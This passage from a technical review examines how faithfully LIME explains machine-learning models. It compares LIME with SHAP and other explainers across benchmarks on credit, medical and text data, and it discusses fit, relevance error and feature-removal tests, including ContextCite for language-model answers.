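| FICO (home-equity credit) | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO (home-equity credit) | neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

These are averages, but some are extreme enough to put a bound on how many explanations failed. No distance can exceed 2, so an average of 0.949 on the FICO GAM means that at least 30% of the explanations were more than 0.5 from the truth. On the COMPAS network, where the average was 0.062, at most 12% were that far off. If a distance above 0.5 counts as a failure, LIME failed often on the FICO GAM and at most occasionally on the COMPAS network.

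Carmichael and Scheirer argue that in high-stakes uses an explainer is only as useful as its worst explanation. One input to the Boston network was a variable based on the proportion of Black residents in each town. LIME roughly matched this variable's average contribution to the predicted price but not how the contribution varied between towns. LIME's error for this variable, normalised by the interquartile range, was 3.04, compared with 0.129 for KernelSHAP. Someone auditing the model for racial bias would have learned little from LIME about how the variable affected the predicted price. In LIME's worst explanation of the Boston GAM, several contributions had the wrong sign.

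For each dataset, Carmichael and Scheirer gave the GAM and the network the same groups of features, so interactions cannot account for the gap between the two kinds of model. The remaining possible explanations are the shapes of the fitted functions and the way the test scores them.

### Slopes, contributions and the choice of zero

LIME can score badly on these tests even when it finds the correct slope. With binning off, its coefficient is roughly a slope, and multiplying a slope by the feature's value gives the true contribution only if the function is a straight line through zero. Suppose a model adds $5 + x$ to its output for some feature, the feature averages zero, and the instance has $x = 1$. The true contribution is 6, but LIME's correct slope of 1 gives a contribution of 1.

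KernelSHAP also returns 1 in this example, because it measures contributions from the average. But Carmichael and Scheirer then add back the average of the true contribution, which is 5, giving KernelSHAP the correct 6. They make no such adjustment for LIME, so LIME scores worse even though both methods returned 1. It is hard to tell how much of the gap in the table comes from this mismatch. Carmichael and Scheirer note that some of the estimated curves followed the true curve at the wrong height, an error the mismatch would produce.

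KernelSHAP's near-zero errors are also not very surprising, because the test measures the quantity that KernelSHAP is designed to estimate. For a model that adds up single-feature functions, that quantity is a feature's true contribution minus its average.

Riccardo Guidotti's 2021 benchmark used the slope as the right answer for tables of numbers. Carmichael and Scheirer object, in an earlier version of their paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), that the slope can be negative while the contribution is positive. For example, a credit model might add more points as income rises to some peak, then fewer beyond it. An applicant just past the peak still gains points from their income, although earning more would lower the score. The objection is sound if the user wants to know what contributed to the score, but the slope is the right answer if they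 want to know what a small raise would do. The slope is also closer to what LIME estimates when binning is off.

A benchmark by Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, gives LIME a better chance by removing interactions altogether. They trained logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers on 20 datasets. The probabilities from these models are not additive, but their log-odds are. For logistic regression,

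$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_Mx_M$$

and the true importance of feature $m$ for one instance is $w_mx_m$. They had LIME explain the log-odds rather than the probability, so the model was exactly additive.

The results still varied widely between datasets, models and individual instances, and the rank correlation between LIME's importances and the true ones was sometimes small or even negative. But when Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues used cosine or Euclidean similarity, LIME was more accurate than the other two methods they tested, SHAP and local permutation importance. Local permutation importance replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the model's output.

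These findings are compatible because the measures respond to different errors. Suppose the true importances of four features are 10, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an explanation gives 10, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The cosine similarity is 0.9996 because the one large value is right. The rank correlation is only 0.2 because two of the three minor features have swapped places. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation because users usually see a short ranked list. But such a list shows only the top features, and a correlation over all features gives the bottom ones just as much influence. They acknowledge that rank correlation can behave badly when a dataset has many unimportant features.

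The contribution treated as the right answer also depends on where a feature's scale puts zero. A model with a weight of 0.9 per degree Celsius makes the same predictions as one with a weight of 0.5 per degree Fahrenheit and a different constant. But at freezing point, temperature contributes 0 on the Celsius scale and 16 on the Fahrenheit scale. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found that preprocessing had a large effect on the measured accuracy of explanations, especially for logistic regression. Some of that effect may come from changes in the right answers rather than in the explanations.

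The same issue probably helps explain why LIME scored better than SHAP on cosine similarity here, when Carmichael and Scheirer found the reverse. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues describe no step that adds SHAP's baseline back, so SHAP would score lower in their comparison because it measures from the average. The ranking of the two methods depends partly on whether the baseline is added back, which has nothing to do with how well either method describes the model.

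### Explanations read as rules

Models made of logical rules allow a different check. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, wanted to let lenders explain decisions without revealing the whole model, and they used LIME as a comparison. Their models make a positive prediction, such as a loan denial, when an applicant meets every condition of at least one rule. A rule might be "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under."

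They treated LIME's explanations as rules too. If certain conditions explain one applicant's positive prediction, anyone else who meets them should get a positive prediction as well. They used the explanations alone to predict the model's output on the test set and counted false positives:

| Dataset | Applicants in the dataset | False-positive rate using LIME's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| FICO | 10,459 | 19.78% |
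| German Credit | 1,000 | 15.71% |
| Loan | 480 | 3.33% |

A false-positive rate is usually defined as the share of the model's negative cases that the explanations mark as positive. On the FICO data, about one in five applicants whom the model predicted would not default met the conditions that LIME had given for another applicant's predicted default.

The false-positive rate doesn't measure the share of explanations that were wrong. One explanation with very broad conditions could produce all the false positives, while an explanation so narrow that it fits only one person produces none, even if it names the wrong features. Zhong and colleagues' own methods add extra conditions to the model's real rule, and one of their baselines adds them at random. All of these have a rate of zero, because adding a condition to a correct rule cannot create a false positive. Like recall, the measure therefore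 doesn't penalize explanations for naming irrelevant features. The Loan rate of 3.33% also represents at most three people, because it is calculated on all or part of a test set of 96 applicants, a fifth of the data.

LIME's output is not really a rule. A positive coefficient for "income below $5,000" means only that such an income raises the score on average, not that it is enough for a denial. Zhong and colleagues say they had to "coerce" LIME into the comparison. The test is still useful because an applicant given a list of conditions as the reason for a denial may well read it as a rule, and on two of the three datasets that reading would often be wrong.

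### Faithful to the model, true of the data

All these tests compare explanations with the model's known workings. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, compared them with known effects in the data. They simulated data in which each feature has a known linear effect on the outcome, trained black-box models on it, and checked whether LIME and SHAP explanations gave the right signs, ranking and most important features. The explanations typically failed to match the known effects, even in sign, and did worse with more features. This happened even when the model predicted well and the features were independent of each other.

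LIME is not necessarily to blame for these mismatches, because the model may have learned the wrong relationship or LIME may have misdescribed the model. Suppose income determines who repays a loan, but a lender's model has learned to use postcode, which is correlated with income. If LIME attributes the model's predictions to postcode, it describes the model correctly, even though postcode doesn't determine repayment. Attributing them to income would misdescribe the model, despite income being the real reason people repay. LIME was similarly correct that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", although the word has nothing to do with religion.

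Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business papers that had used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. Benchmarks can contain the same confusion. Some researchers plant a pattern in a dataset and mark an explanation wrong if it omits the pattern, but as Carmichael and Scheirer point out, a model may predict well without using it. Others compare explanations with features that people have marked as relevant, which tests whether people find an explanation plausible.

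The mismatches that Ragodos and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence about LIME's faithfulness. Increasing some of LIME's parameters brought its explanations significantly closer to the known effects, which suggests that settings matter. But no setting removed the mismatches completely, and changing LIME's settings can't correct a model that has learned the wrong effects.

### How far simple models stand for real ones

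The 90% recall of 2016 and the large errors on GAMs do not contradict each other. An explanation that listed every correct feature with its sign reversed would have perfect recall and the worst possible cosine distance. The models also differed. The features in the 2016 test were words, which are either present or absent, while a GAM's response to a continuous feature can curve, and a straight line fits a curve badly. Ribeiro and colleagues had also tuned LIME, while Carmichael and Scheirer left nearly all its settings at their defaults. Because the two tests differ in all these ways, they cannot show which difference matters most.

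Carmichael and Scheirer think their results understate the problem, because typical neural networks contain more interactions, and more complicated ones, than the test models. If LIME explains even mostly additive models poorly, they argue, nobody should expect it to do well on models with more interactions.

This is plausible, but a model that a person can read easily is not always easy for LIME to explain. In their own results, LIME did better on a convolutional network with 120 pixels as input than on any of the three GAMs. Their random formulas also contain terms such as hyperbolic cosines and cosecants, and are very different from anything a bank or hospital would use. In other ways, the formulas make the test too easy. Their features are independent of each other, as LIME's sampling assumes, while features in real tables are often correlated, so LIME may query a real model on combinations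 that never occur in the data.

The 2016 models are unrepresentative in the opposite direction. A large text classifier may base its decision on hundreds of words. No list of ten could then recover 90% of them, and "the features the model uses" would no longer be a useful standard.

In their 2021 version, Carmichael and Scheirer say that their method can identify a poor explainer but cannot prove that an explainer is faithful for all models. A bad result on a known model refutes the claim that LIME is reliable for every model. Failure rates, however, cannot be generalized to the models in use, because the test models are not a random sample of them. The figure of at least 30% describes one GAM trained on one credit dataset.

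For most deployed models the correct explanation is unknown, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as how well an explanation reproduces the model's output. Carmichael and Scheirer tested whether this is a good substitute by computing the rank correlation between an explainer's accuracy in predicting the model's output and the faithfulness of its contributions. The correlation was 1.0 for the COMPAS network but only 0.2 for the FICO GAM, the model on which LIME's contributions were furthest from the truth.

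## How closely LIME matches trained models, instance by instance

Researchers can compare a surrogate's predictions with the black-box model's at the instance, across its neighbourhood, or where the model's decision changes. A surrogate can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another, so the failure rate depends heavily on which one a study uses.

### The score at the instance

The simplest check is to compare the surrogate's score for an instance with the model's. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, did this for an example from Ribeiro's online LIME tutorial, a random forest trained on the Iris data, which contain four measurements of flowers from three species. In about 20% of the explanations, the surrogate's score differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4. A gap that large could mean, for example,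 a surrogate score below 0.6 for a species to which the forest gave a probability of 1.

This 20% failure rate is one of the few published for LIME that count individual explanations. It comes from one model and a dataset of only 150 flowers, so it represents at most 30 explanations.

A gap of 0.4 also does not prove that LIME named the wrong features. With binned features, the surrogate's score at the instance is the sum of its intercept and all its coefficients. A large gap means that this sum is wrong, but most of the error could be in the intercept. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the sum can be wrong even for a linear model whose features LIME identifies correctly.

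A gap between the surrogate's score and the model's matters more if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold, because the explanation then accounts for a decision the model did not make. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021) introduced LEAF, a software framework for scoring local linear explanations, and used it to look for this problem, among others. One of LEAF's measures, local concordance, is 1 minus the gap, with a floor of zero.

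The paper uses the example of a random forest that predicts from ten features, mainly personality traits, whether someone often consumes caffeine. The forest gave one person a probability of 0.72. Over 50 runs with 5,000 perturbed samples and four features, LIME's average concordance for this person was 0.78, so the average gap was 0.22. A surrogate that was below the forest's probability by that amount would return 0.50, exactly on the threshold. The paper reports that LIME and SHAP sometimes select too few features to account for the model's label, but it doesn't report how often.

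Koriche and colleagues used LIME to explain ten predictions from each of 16 neural networks, and its surrogate missed the network's exact output in all 160 cases. This is less alarming than it sounds, because LIME doesn't force the surrogate to match the network at the instance being explained, and the count treats slight and severe misses alike.

### Fit across the neighbourhood

Most studies instead measure fit over many perturbed samples. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained a neural network with four hidden layers on each of eight datasets. They compared ordinary linear LIME with several variants. Their own variant uses a decision tree with softened splits as the surrogate. Another, GLIME, keeps the linear surrogate but builds LIME's weights into the sampling, so it draws more samples close to the instance. The table gives the average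 R-squared.

| Data | Rows in the dataset | Linear LIME | GLIME | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,797 | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.577 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.960 |
| Wine | 178 | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.518 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.632 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 150 | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.860 |
| Ames housing | 2,930 | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.713 |
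| Diabetes | 442 | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.920 |

On four of the eight datasets, linear LIME reproduced on average at most slightly more than a third of the variation in the network's output. On two others it reproduced nearly nine tenths. Because R-squared cannot exceed 1, the average of 0.886 on the Diabetes data means that at most 23% of the explanations scored below 0.5. On Digits, more than half must have scored below 0.5 unless some scores were negative, which can happen when a surrogate does worse than a constant. A few very negative scores could have pulled the average down.

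The comparison also suggests that LIME fits badly for different reasons on different datasets. On the California data, changing the surrogate from a linear model to a tree raised R-squared from 0.297 to 0.960, so curves or interactions in the network's behaviour were probably the main obstacle. On the breast cancer data, GLIME reached 0.825 with a linear surrogate, which suggests that LIME's sampling was a problem there. Some of that gain may not be real if each method was scored on its own samples, since a smaller neighbourhood is usually easier to fit. A more flexible surrogate does not always fit better, as the plain linear surrogate beat the neural decision tree on the Ames housing data.

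Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ITL-LIME* that LIME fits worse when training data are scarce, because more of its perturbed samples are unlike any real case. This may be true of a given task, but the amount of data does not explain the differences in the table. LIME fitted best on data from 442 diabetes patients, while its score on more than half a million patches of forest was only 0.362.

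The depth of the network may matter more. Linear LIME's fit declined steeply when Bouyahia and Kalogeratos added hidden layers, and they report that it often fell below 0.2 with three or more. That is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the networks had four hidden layers and the average fit was at least 0.243 on every dataset. Fit plausibly declines with depth, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

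LEAF's tests on the caffeine data also showed large differences between types of model. On 100 instances, LIME's surrogates agreed well with linear, logistic and random-forest classifiers but very poorly with a neural network and a support vector machine. Allowing more features did not help much. The neural network and support vector machine were also the most accurate models, at 90% and 93%, whereas the linear and logistic models were about 58% accurate. A lender or hospital that chose a model because LIME could explain it might therefore lose a lot of accuracy. This would not always happen, since a linear model was 97% accurate on the breast cancer data in the same study.

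### Errors caused by the choice of samples

A surrogate may fit its own samples well and still misdescribe the model close to the instance. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tested this by drawing 50,000 new points from a ball around each instance and comparing the surrogate's output with the model's probability at each point. They measured the root-mean-square error, the typical size of the gap, for three kinds of model on five datasets.

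They compared LIME with their own method, HF-LIME, whose surrogate is made of several linear pieces, and LEMON, an earlier method. Like LIME, LEMON fits a linear surrogate, but it draws its samples from the same kind of ball as the test points. Each cell below gives the average error for LIME, then for LEMON, at LIME's default kernel width.

| Data | Naive Bayes | Random forest | Neural network |
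|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.652 / 0.303 | 0.376 / 0.124 | 0.499 / 0.273 |
| Diabetes | 0.387 / 0.257 | 0.247 / 0.100 | 0.242 / 0.145 |
| Breast cancer | 0.513 / 0.001 | 0.367 / 0.065 | 0.985 / 0.228 |
| Credit | 0.405 / 0.237 | 0.320 / 0.145 | 0.650 / 0.321 |
| Liver disease | 0.025 / 0.014 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.471 / 0.297 |

LIME's average error is above 0.5 in four of the fifteen cells. A surrogate that ignored the input and always returned 0.5 would never have an error above 0.5 on a probability.

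An error above 0.5 means that the test points lay in different places from the samples that dominated LIME's fit. The linear shape alone cannot produce such an error, because LIME's regression includes an intercept and so does at least as well as any constant on its own weighted samples. The clearest case is the naive Bayes model for breast cancer, where LIME's error was 0.513. LEMON's error was 0.001, so a linear surrogate could match this model almost perfectly inside the ball.

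Across all the settings that Shrestha and colleagues tried, LEMON's error was on average 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require giving up a linear surrogate. This matters for whether LIME's errors are inherent in the method, because a user can change the sampling and still get a short list of weights.

LIME's errors were much smaller at a kernel width of 0.1, with averages from 0.009 to 0.219. But a model's output barely changes within a very small region, so even a surrogate with useless coefficients can have a tiny error there. This problem would be visible in R-squared, which measures error relative to the variation to be explained. Narrowing the kernel also did not reduce the error steadily. For the naive Bayes model of liver disease, LIME's average error was 0.047 at a width of 0.1, 0.449 at 0.3, and 0.025 at the default.

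The same study reports how much LIME's errors varied between instances, which gives some indication of whether they were widespread or confined to a few. For the random forests, the error averaged between 0.18 and 0.24 over the six kernel widths, depending on the dataset, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.08. Most explanations of these forests must have had errors of roughly the same moderate size. For the naive Bayes model of breast cancer, the average was 0.29 and the standard deviation 0.38. An error can't be negative, so a spread that large suggests that many explanations had small errors and a minority had very large ones. These figures pool six kernel widths, so they don't give an exact failure rate for any of them, but they suggest that LIME's errors can be either widespread or concentrated in a minority of instances, and that the type of model affects which pattern occurs.

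### What would change the decision

People often read an explanation to find out what they could change. If a bank refuses a loan and LIME gives income a large weight, the applicant may want to know how much more income would have been enough. White and d'Avila Garcez tested whether LIME's surrogates could answer such questions. They followed the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed if things had been different.

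White and d'Avila Garcez compared LIME with their own method, CLEAR, on 100 cases from each of five datasets. Their test moves one feature away from its actual value, with the others fixed, until the model's decision flips. This gives the true change required, which they compare with the change estimated from the surrogate's equation. The estimate counts as correct if it is within 0.25 of the true change, apparently measured in standard deviations.

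| Data | Black-box model | LIME's estimates correct | CLEAR's estimates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | support vector machine | 30% | 99.8% |
| Adult (income) | neural network | 26% | 80% |
| Pima (diabetes) | neural network | 20% | 77% |
| Breast cancer | neural network | 14% | 81% |
| Credit card default | neural network | 12% | 55% |

These percentages count individual changes to a feature rather than whole explanations, so they don't imply that 88% of the credit explanations were wrong. The test is also very sensitive to the surrogate's error at the instance, which averaged 8 percentage points for LIME on the credit data. For example, an applicant might score 0.40 under the model and 0.48 under the surrogate, with both scores rising by 0.1 for each standard deviation of some feature. The applicant is then one standard deviation from the threshold of 0.5, but the surrogate's estimate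 is 0.2 standard deviations. That estimate fails the test by a wide margin even though LIME's coefficient is exactly right. Combining the coefficient with the model's own score would give the correct distance.

CLEAR avoids this error because it forces its surrogate to pass through the model's score. It can also use squared terms and interactions, and the results in the table come from a version whose training samples include the points where the decision flips. Without those points, CLEAR still got 39% to 80% of the estimates right. LIME's low scores therefore have several causes. White and d'Avila Garcez attribute them partly to LIME's kernel, which gives too little weight to the region around the decision boundary.

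They acknowledge the objection that LIME's creators did not design it for this purpose, but independent evidence supports the same conclusion. LEAF moves an instance to the nearest point where the surrogate's score reaches 0.5, then checks whether the model's score there is also near 0.5. On the caffeine data, both LIME and SHAP did consistently badly on this test for neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, but could do well for linear and logistic models. LIME's coefficients are therefore a poor guide to changing the decisions of many non-linear models, at least when the change has to be large enough to flip a decision.

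### Inputs that share the named features

People may also read an explanation as a rule and expect everyone who shares the named features to get the same decision. Zhong and colleagues tested this reading, and Koriche and colleagues call its failure rate the relevance error. In their example, the explanation for an applicant's approval is high income and low debt. If the model refuses 2% of applicants with both, the relevance error is 0.02.

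For a linear surrogate with weights $w$, they define it as

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{4}\big(f(z)-f(x)\big)^2 \;\Big|\; w\cdot z = w\cdot x\Big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the instance, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $z$ is a random perturbed sample. The condition on the right keeps only the samples to which the surrogate gives the same score as the instance. Those are normally the samples that match the instance on every named feature, although others qualify if their differences happen to cancel. For a model that outputs only −1 or 1, the relevance error is the share of these samples that get the opposite decision.

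A surrogate can fit well on average and still have a high relevance error. Suppose a model approves applicants with both high income and low debt (+1) and refuses everyone else (−1). The four combinations of income and debt are equally common, the instance being explained is an approved applicant, and the explanation may name only one feature. The table shows the best surrogate that names income.

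| Income | Debt | Model | Surrogate | Error, $\tfrac{1}{4}(f-g)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | +1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| high | high | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| low | low | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| low | high | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The average error is 0.125, on a scale where always giving the wrong decision would score 1. But half of the high-income applicants are refused, so the relevance error is 0.5. The average is lower because the surrogate is perfect on low-income applicants, who are irrelevant to someone asking why this high-income applicant was approved.

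Part of the problem is that the surrogate returns 0 for the instance, while the model returned 1. Anchoring it to the model's score would change its outputs to 1 for high incomes and −1 for low ones, which doubles the average error to 0.25. The relevance error stays at 0.5 because income is still the only feature in the explanation. In this example, the unanchored surrogate fits better only because it returns 0 for high-income applicants rather than 1 or −1.

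For anchored surrogates, Koriche and colleagues prove that the relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the average error, where $k$ is the number of named features and $\sigma$ sets how tightly the samples cluster around the instance (a larger $\sigma$ means a smaller neighbourhood, unlike in LIME's kernel). Each feature keeps its original value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, so at least a share $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ of the samples match the instance on all $k$ features. An anchored surrogate returns $f(x)$ on those samples, so its mean squared error on them equals the relevance error. With five features and $\sigma = 1$, about 21% of the samples match, and the relevance error can be up to 4.8 times the average error. An unanchored surrogate is not guaranteed to meet this bound. In the income example, its relevance error is four times its average error, although the multiplier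 is 2.

Koriche and colleagues tested LIME on neural networks across 16 datasets, eight with yes-or-no decisions and eight with numerical outputs. LIME named five features and received the same 5,000 samples as the competing methods. Its average error was lower than that of their exact anchored method on 13 of the 16 datasets. But both of their anchored methods consistently had lower relevance errors than LIME, regardless of the number of features, neighbourhood size or number of samples.

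LIME's fit in this experiment was weaker than the comparison suggests. For the networks that made decisions, its average error ranged from 0.094 to 0.190, while a surrogate that always returned 0 would have scored 0.25. These figures imply an average R-squared of at most 0.62 on the best of the eight datasets and at most 0.24 on the worst. The fit looks better for the numerical outputs, with typical errors between about 3% and 14% of the output's full range. The decision networks were unusually hard to approximate because they returned only −1 or 1. LIME normally explains a probability, which changes more gradually and is easier for a linear surrogate to fit.

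### Who ran the tests

Nearly all of these figures come from researchers who were proposing a replacement for LIME. They had an incentive to choose datasets and measures that favoured the replacement, and they knew how to tune their own method. Koriche and colleagues judge LIME on relevance, which their methods aim to minimise. Shrestha and colleagues test it on points drawn by the sampling scheme their method uses for training. Both measures are reasonable, but LIME was not built to optimise either.

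Default settings probably also bias the results against LIME. In Shrestha and colleagues' results for naive Bayes on the Wine data, LIME's average error ranged from 0.009 to 0.848 depending on the kernel width, so a careful user could sometimes do far better than the default. But many users never change the settings, and for them the default results are the relevant ones.

White and d'Avila Garcez are an exception because they adjusted LIME's settings for their five-dataset comparison. They tripled the number of perturbed samples to 15,000, switched off binning, allowed up to 14 features and tried several kernel widths. LIME still got at most 30% of the estimates right, so bad settings are unlikely to be the main reason it failed on their test.

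The LEAF paper promotes no rival explainer, so its results are a useful check. It reports that LIME fit better than SHAP when the explanation could name only a few features. It also notes that average fit favours LIME, because LIME's regression is meant to optimise it. An unfair measure is therefore less likely to explain LIME's poor fit to the paper's neural networks.

The choice of test models also favours LIME, since most are small networks and forests trained on tables with a few dozen columns. If LIME's fit declines as networks get deeper, these results understate its errors on larger models. The net effect of these biases is unclear, and the studies disagree too much to give a single failure rate. They support the weaker claim that, with default settings, a poor average fit is common but far from universal for non-linear models of tabular data.

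### Fit scores as a warning sign

Users could tolerate many bad explanations if they could use a fit score to identify which ones to ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users an estimate of fit for this reason. A proper test would need both a fit score and an independent measure of accuracy for each explanation, so that a researcher could count how many bad and good explanations scored below a given threshold. None of the studies above did this, but they contain several cases in which the score would have misled users.

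A user who rejected every explanation with an R-squared below 0.8 would choose badly on two of the invented reviews discussed earlier. They would keep the explanation for the altered two-word review, even though it has a wrong sign, and discard the more useful one for the "must see" review.

The same thing happens with trained models. On the credit data, White and d'Avila Garcez found that LIME's surrogates had an average adjusted R-squared of about 0.7 and classified over 94% of the test cases correctly, but only 12% of their estimates of what would flip a decision were right. CLEAR had a similar problem in one experiment on the Adult data. Without the constraint that forces the surrogate through the model's score, its average R-squared was 0.97, but 41% of its estimates were wrong.

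They distrust R-squared because it averages over the whole neighbourhood, whose samples may not represent the region being explained. A high score can reflect good agreement in places the user doesn't care about.

A low score can also mislead. LEAF's caffeine example measures fit with the F1 score, which here compares the surrogate's predicted labels with the model's. On LIME's neighbourhood, SHAP's surrogate scored 0.375 and LIME's own scored 0.762. Yet following SHAP's explanation brought the person closer to the model's real decision boundary than following LIME's did. This is a single instance, but it shows that ranking two explanations by fit can put them in the wrong order.

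A fit score is still useful. A very low R-squared shows that the coefficients leave out most of what the model does in the neighbourhood, so ignoring it is risky. The gap between the surrogate's score and the model's score at the instance is just as easy to compute, and checking it would have revealed the 20% of Iris explanations that were off by more than 0.4. However, a good result on either measure does not prove that an explanation is correct.

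A user who can query the model can test the particular claim that matters more directly. CLEAR's reports do this for every feature. In one of them, a network gave a patient a 72% probability of diabetes. According to CLEAR's surrogate, the prediction would flip if the patient's standardised glucose level fell from 0.24 to −0.72, but the network's prediction did not flip until −1.08. The report shows both numbers, so a reader can see that the surrogate underestimates how far glucose must fall. The same search would work for any numerical feature that LIME names, though it would take some extra queries.

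However, checking one feature at a time would miss redundant words, like those in the "food" review, because each would look irrelevant on its own. To find out whether the model relies on them, the user has to delete them together.

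## Tests that remove the features an explanation names

Researchers also test explanations by removing several features together. They remove the features that LIME ranks highest and compare the change in the model's output with the change from removing the same number of other features. Suppose a network gives a patient a 0.80 probability of diabetes. If replacing LIME's top three features with their average values lowers the probability to 0.60, while replacing three random features lowers it only to 0.78, then LIME has found features that matter more than most.

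Researchers who work on text call the drop of 0.20 the explanation's comprehensiveness. Another score, sufficiency, is the drop when the model sees only the top-ranked features, so a low value is good. To compute deletion AUC, researchers remove the features one at a time in LIME's order, plot the model's output after each removal, and take the area under the curve. A lower value means the output fell sooner. Researchers can compute these scores for any model because none of them requires a known correct explanation.

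### The 2026 audit of LIME and SHAP

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, ran a removal test on food-security data from Madagascar. The data had 253 records, 83 features and four levels of malnutrition. They trained a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and explained 30 test instances with LIME and SHAP. They then replaced the top $k$ features with their averages and computed

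$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the altered instance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the diabetes example, LIME's features would score 0.75 and the random ones 0.975. A score near 1 therefore means that the prediction hardly moved, and a good explanation should get a low score when $k$ is small.

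Ralinirina and colleagues interpret the score the opposite way. For the neural network, LIME's score fell from 0.984 with three features replaced to 0.734 with 82. They conclude that the top three are "genuinely important" to the network, but by their formula, replacing those three changed its output by only 1.6% on average. The table converts their scores into average changes.

| Classifier | Explainer | 3 features replaced | 10 | 41 | 82 |
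|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | LIME | 12.5% | 18.9% | 22.5% | 24.3% |
| Random forest | SHAP | 14.2% | 20.8% | 23.8% | 24.3% |
| XGBoost | LIME | 37.8% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 38.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Neural network | LIME | 1.6% | 4.3% | 22.7% | 26.6% |
| Neural network | SHAP | 16.1% | 26.6% | 29.7% | 26.5% |

Removing SHAP's top three features changed the neural network's prediction ten times as much as removing LIME's top three. The two methods' results converge at 82 features because the sets of removed features are nearly the same by then.

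The misreading also affects how the audit ranks LIME and SHAP. Ralinirina and colleagues average this score with a measure of stability to get a "Trust Score", which on the neural network is 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP. If larger changes raised the first score instead of lowering it, the Trust Scores would be 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, which would reverse the ranking.

The choice of replacement may explain some of LIME's poor result. Replacing features with their averages suits SHAP, which measures contributions relative to the average. LIME's default coefficients depend on bins, so a feature can get a large coefficient even if its value is already close to the average. Replacing that value would change little. But LIME did almost as well as SHAP on the random forest under the same procedure, so this mismatch doesn't always matter.

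For XGBoost, LIME's score stayed at about 0.62 however many features Ralinirina and colleagues replaced. This flat score is not a sign of a bad explanation. Replacing the first three features changed the prediction as much as replacing 82 did, as one would expect if the model relied on very few features and LIME had found them. If LIME had ranked three irrelevant features at the top, the score would have started near 1 and fallen later, as it did for the neural network.

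Ralinirina and colleagues instead think the model is so confident that removing any features shifts its predictions by roughly the same fraction. Replacing three random features would have tested this, but the audit doesn't include that comparison. If the predictions had still moved by 38%, the score would contain no information about LIME's ranking. If they had barely moved, the result would count in LIME's favour. Under either account, the line is flat because of how the model behaves.

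### Text classifiers

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares LIME, KernelSHAP and a new variant called S1-SHAP with random rankings and with leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and ranks the words by the resulting change. LIME and the two SHAP methods consistently did better than both on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion AUC.

LIME scored close to the other methods. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the change in probability was between 0.563 and 0.569 for LIME and KernelSHAP, and 0.497 for S1-SHAP. On a medical triage task, LIME's sufficiency was −0.096, slightly worse than KernelSHAP's −0.108 and S1-SHAP's −0.124. The negative values mean that the top words alone gave a higher probability than the whole text.

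Together with the 2016 recall test, these results suggest that LIME usually ranks influential words above unimportant ones. They don't show that its coefficients have the right size, because a removal test uses only the ranking.

### Finding the source of a language model's answer

When a language model answers a question using a long article in its prompt, a user may want to know which sentences led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) adapted LIME to this problem in *ContextCite*. Their method deletes each sentence with probability one half and records how likely the model is to give its original answer. After repeating this many times, it fits a lasso regression to the log-odds of that answer. They describe the method as roughly LIME with equal weights for all perturbed samples.

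The articles in ContextCite's tests averaged 32 sentences for news summaries, 42 for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 166 for the Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA. The longest had 872. ContextCite used between 32 and 256 model calls per explanation. In one example, 32 calls were enough for an article of 98 sentences, although an ordinary regression would need at least 99. ContextCite uses Lasso, which can work with fewer calls when only a few sentences matter, because the number it needs then grows mainly with the number of relevant sentences.

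When ContextCite used 32 model calls, removing its top-ranked sentences lowered the answer's log-probability at least as much as removing those chosen by leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients or semantic similarity. This held for Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, both from 2024, and a smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

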